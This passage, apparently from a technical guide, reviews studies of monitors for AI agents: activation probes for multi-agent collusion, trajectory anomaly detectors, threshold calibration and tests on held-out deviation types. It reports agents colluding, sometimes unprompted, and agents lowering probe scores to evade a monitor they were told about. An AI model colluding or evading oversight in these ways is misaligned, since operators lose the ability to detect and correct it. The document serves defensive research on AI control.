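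None of the five statistics was best throughout, and Rose and colleagues link this to testing theory. They write that they know of no uniformly most powerful test for an unknown group of colluders, and that one probably does not exist. The experiments can't prove this conjecture, since a sixth statistic might beat all five. In support, they describe two extremes. If colluders give themselves away rarely but strongly, the best score uses each agent's highest reading over time, whereas if they do so constantly but faintly, it uses the sum of the readings. For the simplified model behind Peak Suspicion, the Neyman–Pearson lemma does rule out a uniformly most powerful test, because each agent's score would need a different test. The question remains open for real activation scores, whose distributions nobody can write down.

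Rose and colleagues also checked a strict threshold. On TRANSFER with Llama, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38 per cent of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, almost exactly what the normal model predicts. That false-alarm rate is uncertain because TRANSFER has only 36 honest runs per model. A rate of 1 per cent can only mean no false alarms among those 36 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 8 per cent.

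### Collusion that nobody asked for

Every colluder in NARCBench is instructed to collude. To test whether the probes also detect collusion without such an instruction, Rose and colleagues borrowed an environment from Shi and colleagues (2026) in which two agents accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds. A bug limits the length of their messages, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check, but some agents accept the work anyway. Rose and colleagues counted at least one colluding agent in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those contained any explicit reasoning about collusion.

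The probes trained on CORE transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. The other three statistics scored between 0.49 and 0.51, about chance, including Peak Suspicion, which had been perfect for Qwen3 on the card game. Rose and colleagues add that some of these agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, in which case even a perfect collusion detector would have scored badly.

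*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, November 2026) offers an explanation for weak transfer of this kind. In earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 committee discussions that also included agents who received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained with the NARCBench recipe could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

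They then trained a stronger probe that had refusers among its normal examples. It caught 86 per cent of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and separated individual colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). When they removed the instruction from the model's input and scored the same messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the fall. But the probe flagged 59 per cent of the groups whose members received the instruction but never acted on it, so it was responding to more than behaviour.

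An operator who holds out types of deviation should also collect normal runs that resemble them. For unauthorised uploads, these might be authorised uploads of equally large files, or runs in which someone asked for an unauthorised upload and the agent declined. Without such runs, a detector can score well by picking up a simple difference between the two sets, such as message length. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, a classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but separated colluders from agents that refused to collude with an AUROC of only 0.54, which is close to chance.

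The test should also use only information available when the alarm is due. A rule that flagged votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it.

### When the scores move

In a follow-up to NARCBench, Das and colleagues (2026) warned the colluding agents that a probe was monitoring them. According to Rose and colleagues' summary, the probes largely kept their ranking performance, but recall (the share of colluding runs caught) at a fixed threshold sometimes dropped sharply.

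Mohsin and Rahman ran a similar test with their own probe and threshold. Recall fell from 87 to 71 per cent when the agents knew about the monitor, and to 55 per cent when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms fell almost to zero too, as in the example where every score drops by the same amount. Most of the lost recall came from a general downward shift in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. These agents tried to evade the probe only because a prompt told them to. Agents that had learned to evade it through training might also change the ranking of the scores, and then a new threshold would not help.

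Changing the task can also shift the scores. When Mohsin and Rahman applied a probe and its threshold from committee votes to code review, the AUROC was 0.994, but the false-alarm rate rose from the intended 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. In the opposite direction, the AUROC was 0.966 and the false-alarm rate was 4.0 per cent. At 10,000 normal runs a day, these rates would mean 250 or 400 false alarms instead of 100. Rewording the same instructions had a similar effect. They removed it by setting the threshold on normal runs with a wording that the probe had not seen in training.

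In their most striking example, they fine-tuned a model on the replies of earlier colluders so that it pursued the same goal without being instructed to, then tested two probes on it. They compared this model with one fine-tuned on honest replies and with the original model.

| Probe | AUROC against honest fine-tuned agents | Colluding runs flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed colluders | 0.995 | 100% | 21% (honest fine-tuned), 28% (original model) |
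| Trained on agents' own choices to join or refuse | 0.93 | 14% | 0% |

Both probes rank colluding agents far above honest ones, but of their two thresholds, each meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, one is far too low for this environment and the other is too high. Nobody could have predicted either failure from the AUROC. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning rather than the goal itself.

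### Constructed anomalies or normal runs alone

Few operators have enough examples of real misbehaviour to hold out several types for testing, so some developers construct anomalies by altering normal runs. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal plans of tool-using agents. The network learns to match each plan to its task and to reconstruct the sequence of steps, and it gives a high anomaly score to plans that match their task poorly or that it reconstructs badly. To test it, Advani used GPT-5 to insert one to three unsuitable steps into normal plans, such as closing the music app halfway through a request for music.

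The network caught 86 per cent of these anomalies on one data set and 93 per cent on another. Its F1 scores, which combine this recall with precision (the share of alarms that are true), were 0.88 and 0.94. Advani set the threshold to maximise F1 on anomalies made in the same way, not to meet a false-alarm budget. The published precision and recall imply that the network flagged roughly 10 per cent of normal plans on the first data set and 4 or 5 per cent on the second.

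Advani also tested the network on failures that GPT-5 had not constructed, which is closer to leaving a type of failure out of training. It caught 86 per cent of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92 per cent of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Neither set contained normal runs, so the test can't rule out that the network would have flagged normal runs from the same sources just as often because the logs looked different from its training data. Language models acting as judges ranked differently on the two sets. GPT-4o Mini caught 96 per cent of the first and 79 per cent of the second, while a DeepSeek model caught 90 and 100 per cent.

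*TrajAD* uses constructed anomalies for training as well as testing. Its developers altered one step of a successful run and had a language model continue it, which produced three types of anomaly: failed tasks, needless extra steps, and runs that continue when the agent should have stopped. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 runs, half of them anomalous. On new runs, its precision was 83 per cent and its recall 82 per cent. If both figures refer to the anomalous class, the model flagged about one normal run in six. The model returns a verdict instead of a score, so an operator has no obvious threshold to adjust.

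In the paper, the developers also tested the detector on a new environment by leaving all runs in which agents act in simulated physical surroundings out of training. Macro-F1 on those runs, averaged over both classes, was only slightly lower than with full training (83.1 against 83.8 per cent). Accuracy in finding the faulty step fell much more, from 53 to 38 per cent. The test is good evidence that the detector can handle a new kind of task, but it doesn't show whether the detector can catch a new kind of anomaly, because the same three types appeared in training and testing.

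The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* learns only from successful runs. It records the agent's activations at each step and measures their distance from the average over those runs. A run's score is the largest of these distances, and the threshold is the score that 10 per cent of successful runs exceed. The test set had 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 were successes that the detector could learn from. Sixty-four is too few for the conformal rule to support a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

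| Detector | Learns from | Source of the threshold | Main result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | Normal plans | Constructed anomalies | F1 of 0.88 and 0.94 | Plans of more than ten steps |
| TrajAD | Normal runs and constructed anomalies | None, returns a verdict | Precision 83%, recall 82% | Locating errors in a new kind of task |
| Distance from successful runs | Successful runs | Scores of successful runs | AUROC 0.79 | Failures without any tool error |

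The results in the table don't show which approach is best, because the test sets and measures differ. The third detector may have scored lower only because the failures it was tested on were harder to detect. Most of the failing agents stopped early and politely handed the task back, whereas an inserted step leaves something odd in the record. When the researchers kept only failures in runs without a tool error, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.62, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.72. Trajectory Guard struggles with long plans largely because it flags valid ones, while the third detector's main problem is missed failures.

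Tuning the weights of the third detector's signals on labelled failures raised its AUROC only from 0.859, with equal weights, to 0.862. A classifier trained on the activations of failed and successful runs did worse than the plain distance. For an operator who expects unfamiliar failures, these results are a modest argument for starting from normal runs and keeping any examples of misbehaviour for the test.

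The same paper shows why the test needs a second environment even when the agent stays the same. A detector that compared the text of a run with that of successful runs had an AUROC of 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when an open model did, while the AUROC of a detector based on activations barely changed. Simple signals can even reverse direction. Failing runs were longer than successful ones in the airline tasks but slightly shorter in the retail tasks, so a score that treated length as suspicious would have worked for the airline tasks but misled the operator on the retail tasks.

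### Changing the threshold, the score or the signals

If normal runs in a new environment raise far more or far fewer alarms than intended, while the AUROC stays high, the operator should change the threshold. The new threshold can be set using only normal runs from that environment. But lowering the threshold because one type of deviation goes undetected exceeds the false-alarm budget and may still miss that type.

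If the false-alarm rate is right but the monitor misses one type of misbehaviour, the operator needs to find out whether the existing signals contain any information about it. One way is to train a classifier on those signals, using labelled examples of that type, and test it on further examples at the same false-alarm rate. This classifier is only for diagnosis. If it catches the type, the signals contain information that the score makes poor use of, so the operator should change the score, perhaps by adding a detector that is allotted a small share of the false alarms.

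If the classifier also fails, and had enough examples to learn from, the monitor probably needs a new signal. Mohsin and Rahman diagnosed monitors that read public messages in this way. They labelled the position each message took and trained the best detector they could on those labels. It caught 5 per cent of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, because in 57 per cent of attempts no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Better scoring of those positions could not have helped much.

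A monitor also needs a different score if it catches a type of deviation but flags normal runs that resemble it. The operator should add those runs to the normal runs used to build the monitor, then check that the monitor still catches the deviation. If it doesn't, it was detecting something that merely accompanied the misbehaviour.

Once the operator has changed the monitor in response to a type of deviation, that type is no longer held out. With six types, a few rounds of improvement would use them all. The operator should therefore keep one or two types unused until the monitor is otherwise finished, and run every new incident through the frozen monitor before anyone uses that incident to improve the monitor.
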